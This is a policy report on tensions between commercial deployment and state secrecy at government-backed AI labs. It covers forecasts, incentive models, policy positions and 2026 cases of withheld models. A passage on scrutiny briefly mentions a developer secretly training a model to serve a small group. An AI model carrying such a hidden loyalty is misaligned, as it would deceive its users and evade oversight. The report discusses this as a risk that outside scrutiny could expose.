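# Conflict between commercial deployment and state secrecy in a government-backed AI lab

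## What a lab and its government backer each want

A government-backed AI lab is a developer of AI systems that has private owners or customers but relies on a state for funding, contracts, share capital, security or protected status. Such a lab makes money through deployment, which means making a model available to people outside the lab through a product, an interface for software developers, or publication of the model itself. But a model may have a strategic capability, meaning it can do something that gives a state, or would give its rival, a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Officials then have a reason to want it withheld from some or all outsiders, for a time or indefinitely.

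With nuclear energy, the US government ran the Manhattan Project first and opened the way for private power plants only with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. By contrast, *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that private companies lead in AI while researchers are still discovering what the technology can do. A state that wants secrecy therefore has to ask for it from companies that already have customers and shareholders.

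### Forms of backing and their likelihood

Government backing ranges from a purchase contract to ownership. A contractor lab builds or supplies models for the state and stays private. A consortium member works alongside other labs under government coordination. A part-owned company counts the state as a shareholder, as the chipmaker Intel now does. A state laboratory belongs to a government agency, but a private firm may run it. For example, the US Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and a private-sector partner operates it.

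*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, estimates how likely these forms are. They asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy to assume that someone in the United States builds, by the end of 2035, an AI system that speeds up research on AI algorithms tenfold. The participants then estimated the chance that the first such system would come from a project led by the US government. The average was 34%, with the policy experts at 40% and the forecasters at 28%. Participants also divided their estimates among five forms.

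| Form | How the project runs | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more labs, whoever owns them | 14% |
| Contractor | One private lab agrees to a government contract and does all the work | 9% |
| State laboratory | One government lab does all the work | 4% |
| Nationalised company | A private lab starts the work and a government lab finishes it | 4% |
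| Compelled company | The government uses legal powers to make one private lab do the work | 3% |
| Part-owned company | The state holds a minority of the shares | No separate forecast |

Participants gave mostly practical reasons. Four expected the government to avoid picking a winner, which favours a consortium. Four thought government labs were too far behind in computing power and talent to catch up. Three cited the political climate as a reason against nationalisation, and one thought employees might resign in protest.

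The 34% estimate is uncertain. The average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%, and three hours of discussion barely changed anyone's forecast. Historical cases suggest a higher figure. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also compiled 35 past US innovations in five groups, and a simple model that weights the groups equally gives a 59% chance of a government-led project. The definition matters more than either of these points. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. The 34% therefore excludes a lab that depends on defence contracts but makes its own training decisions, which this report counts as government-backed. The figure is better read as a lower bound on how often the conflict could arise.

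Other forecasts use a looser definition of control. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), with 82 forecasters, gave a 20% chance of this happening before 2029. In March 2026, traders on Kalshi, a market where people bet money on events, put the chance that the government takes operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 at 37%, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company*. Octagon AI later recorded 40%. Government control of one small project would be enough to resolve either question as yes, so neither is a forecast of wholesale nationalisation.

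Milder forms of control look more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union restricts the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Metaculus' *Will the US government mandate security clearance* (2025) put the chance at 40% that clearances would become compulsory before 2028 for research leaders at any of three top labs. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (summer 2026) similarly argues that the most likely American outcome resembles the defence industry, with private ownership, dependence on public support, cleared staff, and government priority in a crisis. China has stronger means of coercion, but according to the same article it has less need to seize labs,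 since it can steer private ones through procurement, model registration and the allocation of computing power. In both countries, then, the typical lab would still be a company that depends on sales.

### What the lab needs and what the state wants hidden

A lab has four commercial needs: revenue, launches, publication and returns for its investors.

CNAS divides a lab's possible sources of revenue into businesses, consumers, governments and the lab's own use of its models, so the state is usually one customer among many. Launches keep those customers from moving to a competitor and are also aimed at investors. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 about a week after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* describes that timing as calibrated for commercial effect. Publication is less directly about money.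 It helps a lab recruit researchers who want credit for their work and lets outsiders check its claims.

Investors want a return on very large sums. Anthropic alone has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, according to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Investors are also entitled to information, because a company that offers shares to the public must disclose its risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus has about 94 pages of such warnings. One is that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

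Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of other people the company affects and a stated public purpose. This gives the board some room to accept a loss for the sake of safety. But the stated purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity, and a government request to withhold something for one country's advantage may or may not serve it.

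A state may want to hide four things. The first is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. The second is the model's outputs, such as a list of unknown flaws in a widely used operating system. The third is the algorithms and training recipes that a rival could use to build its own version. The fourth is the fact that a capability exists, because rivals who learn of it know where to spend their money and potential targets know to protect themselves.

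A launch exposes the existence of a model's capabilities, its outputs, its weights and its training methods to very different degrees. When OpenAI announced in 2026 that it would soon release its Astra model broadly, it said that the model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that field, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. The announcement immediately told foreign intelligence services, as well as customers, that the capability existed, but the release plan kept the most dangerous outputs off general sale. A company can sell access to a model while keeping the weights on its own servers and its training methods secret, although competitors can still collect the model's answers and train on them. Even partial withholding can disrupt customers' work,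 and OpenAI warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse and slow it down or stop it.

A lab that sells access to a closed model and its government backer both want to keep the weights and most of the lab's methods secret. The lab already guards them because competitors would steal them, although the state may want stronger security than the lab would pay for. The two disagree mostly about whether to keep the model's outputs and existence secret, since the lab sells the outputs and has to advertise the model. If a lab publishes its weights or research, they disagree about those too.

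The conflict can be sharp in cybersecurity. Companies value a model that finds software flaws because they can then repair them, while an intelligence agency values it partly because it finds flaws that others have not repaired. The Cairo Review mentions reports from June 2026 that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. If many customers had the same tool, some of those vulnerabilities would presumably get fixed.

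Governments also have conflicting goals. CNAS lists both a lead over China and the worldwide spread of American AI among US security interests. The second goal requires foreign customers, and a government that keeps too much secret loses them to competitors.

### Two principals and a task nobody can measure

Economists would call the relation between state and lab a principal-agent problem. The state, as principal, relies on the lab, as agent, to act for it, but the lab has its own aims and knows things the state does not. The gap in knowledge is wide. *The AI Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, says the leading labs understand what they are building better than the regulators do. The lab also answers to a second principal, its investors, who measure success mainly in money.

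In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed incentives for an agent who has several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Suppose a lab's staff divide their effort between sales and secrecy. Sales appear in the accounts every quarter, but careful secrecy is hard to measure because it looks the same as carelessness that nobody has yet exploited. A strong reward for sales then raises total effort but draws effort away from secrecy.

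In a simple case of their model the best reward has a short formula. Let *s* be the value to the principal of one more unit of effort on sales, *c* the value of one more unit on secrecy, and *k* the amount of secrecy effort lost with each extra unit on sales. If the principal can measure sales exactly and secrecy not at all, and the staff take some care over secrecy without being paid for it, the best reward per unit of sales effort is

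*s* − *k* × *c*.

With invented values of 4 for *s*, 10 for *c* and one half for *k*, the best reward is −1, so the principal would do best to discourage sales slightly, even though it likes them. If *k* is only one fifth, the best reward rises to 2.

Customers and investors, not the state, set the lab's rewards, and they give secrecy much less weight than the state does. The state cannot simply add a bonus for secrecy, because it cannot observe the secrecy it would be paying for. Holmström and Milgrom discuss two other remedies: restricting what else the agent may do, and giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. In a lab, the first might be a ban on certain sales, and the second a separate team with security clearances and no revenue target.

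The result holds only if the two tasks compete for effort. Guarding the weights protects both the lab's sales and the state's secret, so *k* may be negative there, in which case commercial pressure would help. The model gives most cause for worry about outputs and announcements.

### A bargain, and how it fails

The lab and the state may still be able to reach a deal. Suppose that withholding a capability for two years is worth 10 to the state and costs the lab 6 in lost profit, in any unit of money. Any payment between 6 and 10 leaves both better off than a launch would. At 8, each gains 2. If the lab stood to lose 12, no payment would be acceptable to both, and on these figures the lab should launch. Under this arrangement, the capability stays secret when secrecy is worth more to the state than it costs the lab, and the state covers the lab's loss. Such a deal can fail for several reasons.

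Neither side knows the other's figure, and each has a reason to misstate its own. Suppose secrecy is worth 10 to the state, which thinks not launching is equally likely to cost the lab 6 or 9. If the state offers 9, the lab always accepts and the state gains 1. If it offers 6, the lab accepts half the time, and the state gains 4 when it does, or 2 on average. The state therefore offers 6. Whenever the lab's true cost is 9, it refuses and launches, although both sides would have gained from a deal at 9.5.

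The parties may also be unable to define what they are trading, because a contract has to describe the capability and labs often learn what a model can do only after training it. Officials may be unable to describe it even then. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign users of two models, its letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Vague terms can force the parties to negotiate again at a bad time, when the model already has the capability and a competitor is about to launch.

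The state also has to check that the lab complies. It can see a public release, but it will have much more trouble detecting a private demonstration for a large client or a method that a departing researcher remembers. If a lab could take the payment and still secretly earn its 6, and the state caught one breach in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 60 to make breaches unprofitable.

Once the lab has waited two years, it has lost its 6, and a new administration or a reluctant Congress may stop paying. A government that can legally impose secrecy without paying also has less reason to offer 6 at all. Some participants Anderson-Samways and Delaney consulted thought that companies might cooperate because they feared coercion later. A payment agreed under that threat is a poor measure of what withholding cost the lab.

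The two parties can also strike a bargain that suits them but harms others. If the withheld model would have helped hospitals repair their software, and they lose 7 without it, then adding the lab's loss of 6 brings the total loss from secrecy to 13, for a benefit of 10. The deal at 8 still goes ahead. The parties may also withhold too little if a launch would help criminals, because the lab's 6 doesn't include that harm and the state's 10 may not either.

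Governments and labs have three main tools for handling these failures. With classification, the government marks information as secret by law and punishes anyone who gives it to people without clearance, so it does not need the lab's agreement. An exclusivity clause is a contract term that reserves a capability, or a period of access to it, for one customer. Compensation is a payment to the lab or its investors for what they lose, either because the parties agreed on it or because a court finds that the government has taken private property.

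## Three views of which aim should give way

Classification, exclusivity clauses and compensation are ways to carry out a decision about secrecy. Writers on AI policy disagree about what to decide when a lab wants to sell a capability that its government wants hidden. Some would put secrecy first, some would put deployment first, and others think a well-designed arrangement can serve both aims. Most of them were writing in 2024 and 2025 about the larger question of whether the US government should merge or take over the leading labs, so their position on any single launch is partly an inference.

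### Secrecy should prevail

The best-known version of this view comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts a government-led project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, set out what such a project would need. They work at the firm Gladstone AI, and they spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and builders of data centres. Between them, these writers rely on four premises:

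1. A lead of a few months over a rival state could decide a military conflict.
2. Private labs leak, and only a government can stop a foreign intelligence service that makes them its top target.
3. Competition rewards a lab for launching early and neglecting security.
4. The most capable systems will in practice be weapons, so the state should decide who uses them until the danger has passed.

Premise 1 depends on how fast AI improves. Aschenbrenner expects AI to compress a century of technological progress into a few years. If that takes four years, a three-month lead would be worth about six years of ordinary progress, which might be enough to give one side weapons the other cannot counter. A large lead also lets a careful developer delay a training run for three months to look into a warning sign, which it probably could not do if a rival had just copied its model.

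Premise 2 concerns that kind of copying. Harris and Harris point out that a rival who steals a model's weights cancels the owner's lead in training and may come out ahead, because the rival still has its own discoveries and an unspent budget. Methods are even easier to take. Lab researchers told them that a single algorithmic insight can make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes. A former OpenAI researcher said that two security flaws went unrepaired for months, and that together they would have let someone reach and copy some of the company's most valuable material. Harris and Harris conclude that American labs have no lead to protect until they are secure. They argue that faster progress before then helps China at least as much as the United States.

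One former OpenAI researcher guessed that companies neglect security, despite its value, because executives expect at most a mild punishment for this but would lose their influence if they fell behind a competitor. This fits Holmström and Milgrom's model. There is also written evidence for premise 3 in Anthropic's own safety policy. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which takes no side on whether the government should run AI development, notes that the policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

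Premise 4 rests on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Private companies are allowed to make components for them but not to possess a finished weapon. Aschenbrenner wants something similar for the first superintelligent systems, and he expects civilian sales to follow. His example is Boeing, which built bombers with the US military before it used the same technology in the 707 airliner. Today Boeing can sell stealth fighters only to the government but sells civilian jets freely. He also expects developers to keep publishing models that are a couple of years behind the best. The secrecy he proposes is therefore temporary, although he gives no rule for when it should end.

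Some of this case is hard to check. Harris and Harris rely mostly on anonymous sources and redacted parts of their text. Aschenbrenner calls his main claim a description of what will happen. A forecast that governments will take control is not a reason why they should, though he also calls the project the only sane option. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes another of his forecasts, that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, but the forecast is difficult to score because successful spying can go undetected. Harris and Harris advised readers in April 2025 to assume that China already had every algorithmic secret the US labs knew. If they were right, hiding those methods from customers would have gained nothing. They answer that past leaks are a bad reason to leak future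 discoveries.

A more serious difficulty is that keeping a model off the market does not stop a spy from copying it. Premises 1 and 2 are therefore good reasons to guard the weights and methods, which a lab selling access to a closed model wants to do anyway, but they do not on their own justify stopping a launch. That takes premise 4, or evidence that a launch itself reveals a great deal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplies part of the missing step in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could help an army with planning, logistics, weapons research and hacking even if nobody designed it for military use. A government might then restrict sales abroad, and perhaps at home.

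Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, questions premises 1 and 2 more directly. If Washington merges its labs, Beijing may respond by merging its own and trying harder to steal American models, so the lead may not grow. The US government could instead set high security standards for several private labs and make the labs pay to meet those standards. Companies expecting enormous profits would have a reason to comply. It is uncertain whether any private lab could meet the standards. Harris and Harris say a lab would need help from the intelligence agencies, but such help does not require the state to control what the lab sells.

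### Deployment should prevail

Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, want a large national AI programme, but an open one. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose the Apollo Moon programme as the model. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (2024) is a direct reply to Aschenbrenner that accepts his forecasts about AI and disputes what governments will do about them. The case for deployment draws on these essays and on several points that writers elsewhere in the debate concede:

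5. A country gains more strength from using AI widely than from inventing it first.
6. Attempts to lock up the knowledge will fail.
7. The state can keep its own applications secret without controlling the underlying model.
8. Sales pay for the next model.
9. Defenders need the tools that attackers will have.
10. Hidden systems escape outside scrutiny.

For premise 5, Chessen and Martell compare the Manhattan Project with Apollo, each of which cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was a secret military programme aimed at one product, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced guidance and propulsion technology with many uses. They think AI is more like Apollo because it is useful in so many fields, and they cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that technological power depends on how well a country spreads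 a technology through its economy. They also warn that a race to build the largest system would suit China, which planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

The comparison with Apollo is limited because no company's revenue depended on selling Moon flights, so NASA never had to choose between commercial sales and secrecy. The nuclear comparison is also uncertain. Chessen and Martell say that nuclear power lost public trust through its association with weapons, despite causing only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. Aschenbrenner describes the same history as a success, in which private nuclear energy flourished after a secret government start until environmentalists stopped it. In both accounts, public opposition caused the decline, but neither shows that the opposition came from secrecy rather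 than, for instance, fear of radiation, which Chessen and Martell also mention.

Premise 6 has some support from the other side. Chessen and Martell say that knowledge of modern AI has spread irreversibly since the transformer, the design behind most language models, appeared in 2017. Harris and Harris describe a newer case, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek used three fairly simple techniques that together made its training more than ten times as efficient, and then published them. They use this case to show how valuable a secret can be, and they say American labs develop the same kind of advantage internally. But it also suggests that a capable rival may find such techniques without stealing them. It doesn't show how quickly a rival would find them, and if premise 1 is right, a few months of secrecy would still be valuable.

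Premise 7 comes from *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*. Armies need electricity, steel, explosives and computing, yet the state merely buys them. A B-2 bomber needs jet engines and electricity, but a rival who has both still cannot build one without the blueprints and the engineers. A government can therefore leave the early stages of production open and keep the last few secret. The essay applies this to AI with a result from SWE-Bench, a test that uses real programming problems. GPT-4 solved about 2% of them by itself and between 14% and 23% inside Devin, a commercial product that surrounded it with tools and instructions. If the surrounding software and the secret data matter so much, the state can protect those and let the lab sell the model.

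A reader replying to the essay made the good objection that training a leading model involves an expensive step that a rival cannot reproduce, but can skip by copying the weights. Electricity has no such step. The argument also weakens as models need less added software, and the programming figures are from 2024. Cybersecurity is the hardest case. If, as reported, the National Security Agency has used Anthropic's Mythos to search Chinese networks for flaws, the model itself supplied much of the capability, and other organisations can use the same model. Premise 7 is more convincing for tasks such as military planning, where a customer without the classified data gets much less from the model.

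The best figures for premise 8 come from writers who favour secrecy. Harris and Harris reported that the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. That was equal to almost 20% of the US government's discretionary budget, the part Congress decides each year, and about three times Chessen and Martell's estimate of the annual cost of a modern Apollo programme. Investors supplied the money because they expected a return, and Harris and Harris doubt that the government could replace all of it. Bostrom likewise says that one advantage of private ownership is that the state would not need to find such sums. A ban on selling the best models would therefore threaten the funding of the next ones. The size of the shortfall would depend on how much customers would still pay for the second-best model.

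Premise 9 gets little attention in these essays. Chessen and Martell list advanced cyber defence among the uses that a public programme should aim for, but don't develop the argument. A software flaw remains dangerous until each organisation that runs the software has repaired its own copy, and no government can do all the repairs. Aschenbrenner also wants defence to come first, including the protection of critical infrastructure against hacking. So the disagreement is about who chooses the defenders. The state could pick trusted partners, which are organisations that may use a model before or instead of the general public. Alternatively, a lab could sell to anyone who pays, which would reach small organisations that no official would think of, but also attackers.

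Scrutiny, the subject of premise 10, concerns people with no stake in either the lab or the state. Chessen and Martell think secret and centralised development would concentrate power and confirm the public's worst suspicions. Forethought describes how merging the labs could lead to this by removing the outsiders who have both the skill to detect wrongdoing and a competitive reason to expose it. They might otherwise discover, for example, that a developer had trained a model to serve a small group in secret. But commercial labs also hide things. Dozens of people in government and in the labs complained to Harris and Harris that company policy teams filter what officials learn. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but the lab may be using a stronger one internally.

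Chessen and Martell still want the government to help test for security threats, and they call expensive models critical national assets that need protection from theft. But they object to hiding the technology from the society that is supposed to benefit from it.

### Dividing the two by design

Other proposals try to give the state the secrecy it most needs while leaving the lab something to sell. They differ in what they divide: the customers, the versions of the model, the period of secrecy or the ownership of the company. All of them need some combination of three further premises:

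11. A lab can sell most of what its models do while the state reserves the strategic part.
12. Somebody still has a reason to release what no longer needs hiding.
13. Owners will believe a government that promises to repay them or to leave their company alone.

Under staged release, one group of users gets a model first, and others get it later or in a weaker form. Forethought suggests a version in which a single government-backed project would only train models and test their safety. The project would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. For a world with several labs, Forethought suggests requiring the leading lab to sell the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

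Such a rule has an interesting property. Suppose that the effective compute of the best model grows by a factor of *g* each year. A model with a tenth as much is then

1 / log₁₀ *g* years

behind. If *g* is 4, the delay is about 20 months. If *g* is 10 it is a year, and if *g* is 100 it is only six months. When progress speeds up, the rule releases models sooner, just when officials who believe premise 1 would most want to keep them. A fixed delay of two years has the opposite fault. The product on sale would have a sixteenth of the best model's effective compute if *g* is 4, and a ten-thousandth if *g* is 100. Customers would by then probably have gone to a foreign competitor. A workable scheme might need to review the delay as the pace of progress changes, which gives the two sides something else to argue about.

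Forethought wants these rules to stop a leading developer from hoarding its capabilities, so the rules set a minimum level of release, whereas an official concerned about secrecy wants a maximum. The proposals are compatible only if the maximum is above the minimum. Forethought also doubts premise 12 for a single project. Competing companies sell better models to more people because otherwise they lose business. A monopoly doesn't face that pressure, and the government can reverse a rule that makes it share its models.

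Part of *Soft Nationalization* (2024), from the research group Convergence Analysis, discusses separate versions of a model. The essay defines soft nationalisation as a gradual increase in government control without full ownership. It predicts that the United States will combine measures of this kind, but does not recommend them. One is a partnership between a lab and the government to build models specifically for military or official use. Others restrict who may buy a model without changing the model itself. These two kinds of measure would affect a lab's income very differently. The effects on sales in the table are inferences from how each measure would work.

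| Measure | What the state gains | Likely effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to models and test results | A warning before launch | Little, unless officials ask for a delay |
| Identity checks on customers | Knowledge of who uses the model | Higher costs and some lost customers |
| Approval of large contracts | A veto over individual sales | Slower deals and less certain revenue |
| Lists of permitted or banned customers | Control over whole groups of users | Loss of entire markets |
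| A separate military model | A capability that other customers lack | Extra income, with the public model still on sale |
| A state agency as sole distributor | Control over every customer relationship | The lab no longer chooses its customers |

A separate military model looks like the most attractive option for a lab, since it would not have to withdraw any product from the market. This works if the military version gets its strength from secret data or special training, but not if the public model already has the capability that worries officials, because they would then have to weaken or restrict that model. The Boeing comparison has the same weakness, because a bomber and an airliner are different aircraft, while the same AI model may both repair a hospital's software and find a way to break into it.

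A state could also pay a lab to wait. Harris and Harris come close to this in their plan for financing a national project. Once it was clear that the project could sell a model securely, it would pass the profits to the original private investors. If several labs merged, it could divide the money according to their market values at the time. The government would pay directly for security, oversight and research on controlling the systems, which investors have little reason to fund. It could also offer investors better tax treatment.

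This plan keeps private investment coming in without promising that every model will reach the market. But investors would bear much of the risk. An investor who could earn 15% a year elsewhere needs about 132 in two years to make up for not receiving 100 now, and would want more if the sale might never happen. The project would also decide when a model was safe to sell. If officials ran it and had no competitor to fear, they would have good reason to be cautious, and investors' returns would depend on how cautious they were. A fixed payment for each month of delay would move that risk to the state.

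In Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more companies build AGI, and investors around the world can buy their shares, including citizens and governments of rival countries. He suggests a possible limit of 20% for any one country. Some shares could carry many more votes than others. The host government, probably the United States, could still block dangerous products, halt development until a company met safety and security standards, and require vetting of technical staff. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

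Wide ownership could change the owners' incentives in two ways. Shareholders of a company whose products affect the whole world also live with the effects, so they may care about more than profit, and wide ownership would make that true of more people. Rival states that own part of the company would have less reason to sabotage it or race against it. Bostrom claims only a modest effect. He thinks China, for example, might continue its own programme even with a large shareholding, because Washington could still restrict what the company sold abroad.

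Bostrom's model, however, leaves the government with the most important power in the dispute between revenue and secrecy, which is the power to ban a company's best product. The promises he lists protect owners only against confiscation, so after a ban the shareholders would keep their shares but lose the income. Several of his safeguards would also make secrecy harder. He suggests placing data centres, and possibly weights, in other countries so that no single government could seize everything, but each additional site would be another place from which the weights could be stolen. He adds that this should go only as far as security permits, which may not be far.

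Selling shares to the public creates another conflict because, as Bostrom notes, disclosure rules could reveal strategically sensitive information to competitors. Anthropic's plan to list its shares has made this a practical problem. Bostrom mentions possible ways around it: a listed holding company could own part of a lab that stayed private, regulators could waive some of the rules, or the company could list somewhere that requires less disclosure. Each would protect secrets by giving investors less information about what they own. A state that wanted both foreign investment and secrecy could also restrict foreign shareholders' votes and access to information, as the United States already does with defence companies.

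Governments might instead own the company jointly and run it as a business. Forethought discussed such a model in a January 2026 interview about treating AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon. The precedent is Intelsat, which built a worldwide satellite communications network. Member countries invested in it, received a return, and held votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The owners' income depended on wide deployment, which a secret project has to avoid. Even so, Bostrom points out that the Soviet Union built a competing network and several other countries launched their own satellites.

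A secret government project can also be divided. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a team developing ways to verify international agreements could sit outside the core project with less demanding security clearances, since its technology is less sensitive. For outside scrutiny, she points to the reports that US inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government agencies, send to Congress. The public gets a version of the Defense Department's reports within 60 days, with material that would threaten national security removed. She thinks the existing watchdogs lack the technical knowledge to oversee AI and proposes a specialised one. This would answer part of premise 10, though the government would still decide what to remove from the public version.

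### Six questions that divide the views

None of these writers wants the weights of the best models stolen or every capability kept secret forever. Their remaining disagreements depend on six cruxes, which are questions whose answers should change somebody's mind.

The government's legal power over a lab comes first because it determines whether the government has to bargain. Aschenbrenner expects the labs to merge "voluntarily", and his quotation marks suggest some pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence, might allow the government to monopolise the computing power that large training runs need. She adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. If the government has no legal power over a discovery a lab made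 with private money, it can use premises 1 to 4 to judge how much secrecy is worth to it, but it must then persuade the lab to agree.

The time a state gains from secrecy depends on how soon rivals make the same discovery. If a lab withholds a method for 24 months and a rival finds it independently after five, the state has gained five months, while the lab may have lost two years of sales. Premise 6 would then be right for practical purposes, even if nobody leaked anything. If rivals typically needed three years, the state would gain the full two years, and the secrecy view would be much stronger. The time to rediscovery may differ between a general training method, which many laboratories are looking for, and a flaw in one piece of software.

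Withholding can cause losses beyond the lab's sales. A senior researcher at one leading lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers were born abroad, so strict clearance rules could exclude some of the people who make the discoveries. Harris and Harris accept that security can slow research enough to lose the lead it is meant to protect. Premises 5, 8, 9 and 10 each add a possible loss. Comparing these losses with the value of a lead would require knowing how much extra customers pay for the newest model, how many researchers would leave, and what damage follows when defenders don't have the model.

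Contract terms are the main test of premise 11. A clause that reserves a capability for the state has to define the capability and specify how long the reservation lasts, who can extend it, and what happens if a competitor launches something similar in the meantime. A simpler term is a first-look right, which lets the state see a model or finding before anyone else outside the lab. This gives officials time to prepare without necessarily stopping the sale, but it is of little use if they want nobody else to have the capability.

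Payment matters to people on all sides. Supporters of secrecy might ask for less of it if they had to pay its full cost, and a lab would have less reason to resist if it were fully compensated. Payment can have these effects only if premise 13 holds.

Payment might matter less if ownership gave the lab and the state the same aim. Bostrom's worldwide shareholders would mostly gain from wide sales. A government with a stake would gain too, but its intelligence agencies would still want the capability hidden, and it would have the legal power to hide it. It might value the secret far more than its dividend, in which case the private shareholders would bear most of the loss.

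## How Washington held back commercial models in 2026

During 2026 the US government used requests, threats and export law to delay or stop several commercial AI models. The public cases involve Anthropic and OpenAI, private companies whose models federal agencies tested and used. The government owned no part of either company and did not run its research.

The table outlines each case, starting with one in which Anthropic withheld a model on its own initiative.

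| Model | Who went without it | For how long | Stated or reported reason | Who decided | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Everyone except about 50 organisations | From 7 April | Misuse by hackers | Anthropic | A successor with stronger safeguards, Fable 5, went on general sale on 9 June |
| Mythos Preview, wider access | About 70 more organisations | About five weeks | Reportedly, the government's own need for computing power | Anthropic, after the White House objected | Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June |
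| Fable 5 | Foreign nationals by order, everyone in practice | 18 days | Use by foreign military intelligence | Commerce Secretary | He withdrew the order on 30 June |
| Mythos 5 | The same | 14 days for approved organisations | The same | Commerce Secretary | Partial exemption on 26 June, then withdrawal of the order |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except about 20 companies | 13 days | Strong hacking abilities that officials wanted to test | OpenAI, at the government's request | General release on 9 July |
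| Several unnamed models | Not public | Not public | Not public | The administration, reportedly | Not public |

### Anthropic's own limits on Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Attackers could use the same skill to break into systems, so the company decided against a general release. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The partners and other organisations would look for and repair weaknesses in their own systems before other developers built similar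 models.

Anthropic still planned to charge for Mythos, its restricted model. After up to $100 million of free use, partners would pay $25 for each million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. OpenAI later charged $5 and $30 for the same amounts on the strongest version of GPT-5.6. A lab can therefore charge a high price for a model it keeps off general sale, though to far fewer customers. Keeping others out was harder. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos without permission on the day of the announcement.

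The administration was seeking wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model by 17 April, when the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited the White House, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Two days later, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using the model, even though the agency belongs to the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early March. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, traces that dispute to a contract in which the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

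At the end of April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) puts the planned total at 120. An administration official confirmed the objection to Lowenkron and Anderson, but the reason for it is less certain. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve new users without affecting the government's use. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply: "Compute is not a constraint".

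On 2 June Anthropic admitted roughly 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, about twice the number officials had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government, but does not explain what happened to the officials' objection. If the Journal's sources were right, officials opposed other customers because they wanted more of the model's capacity for themselves. Anthropic could relieve that competition by adding computers, but more computers would not protect a secret, which loses value with each new person who learns it.

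### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

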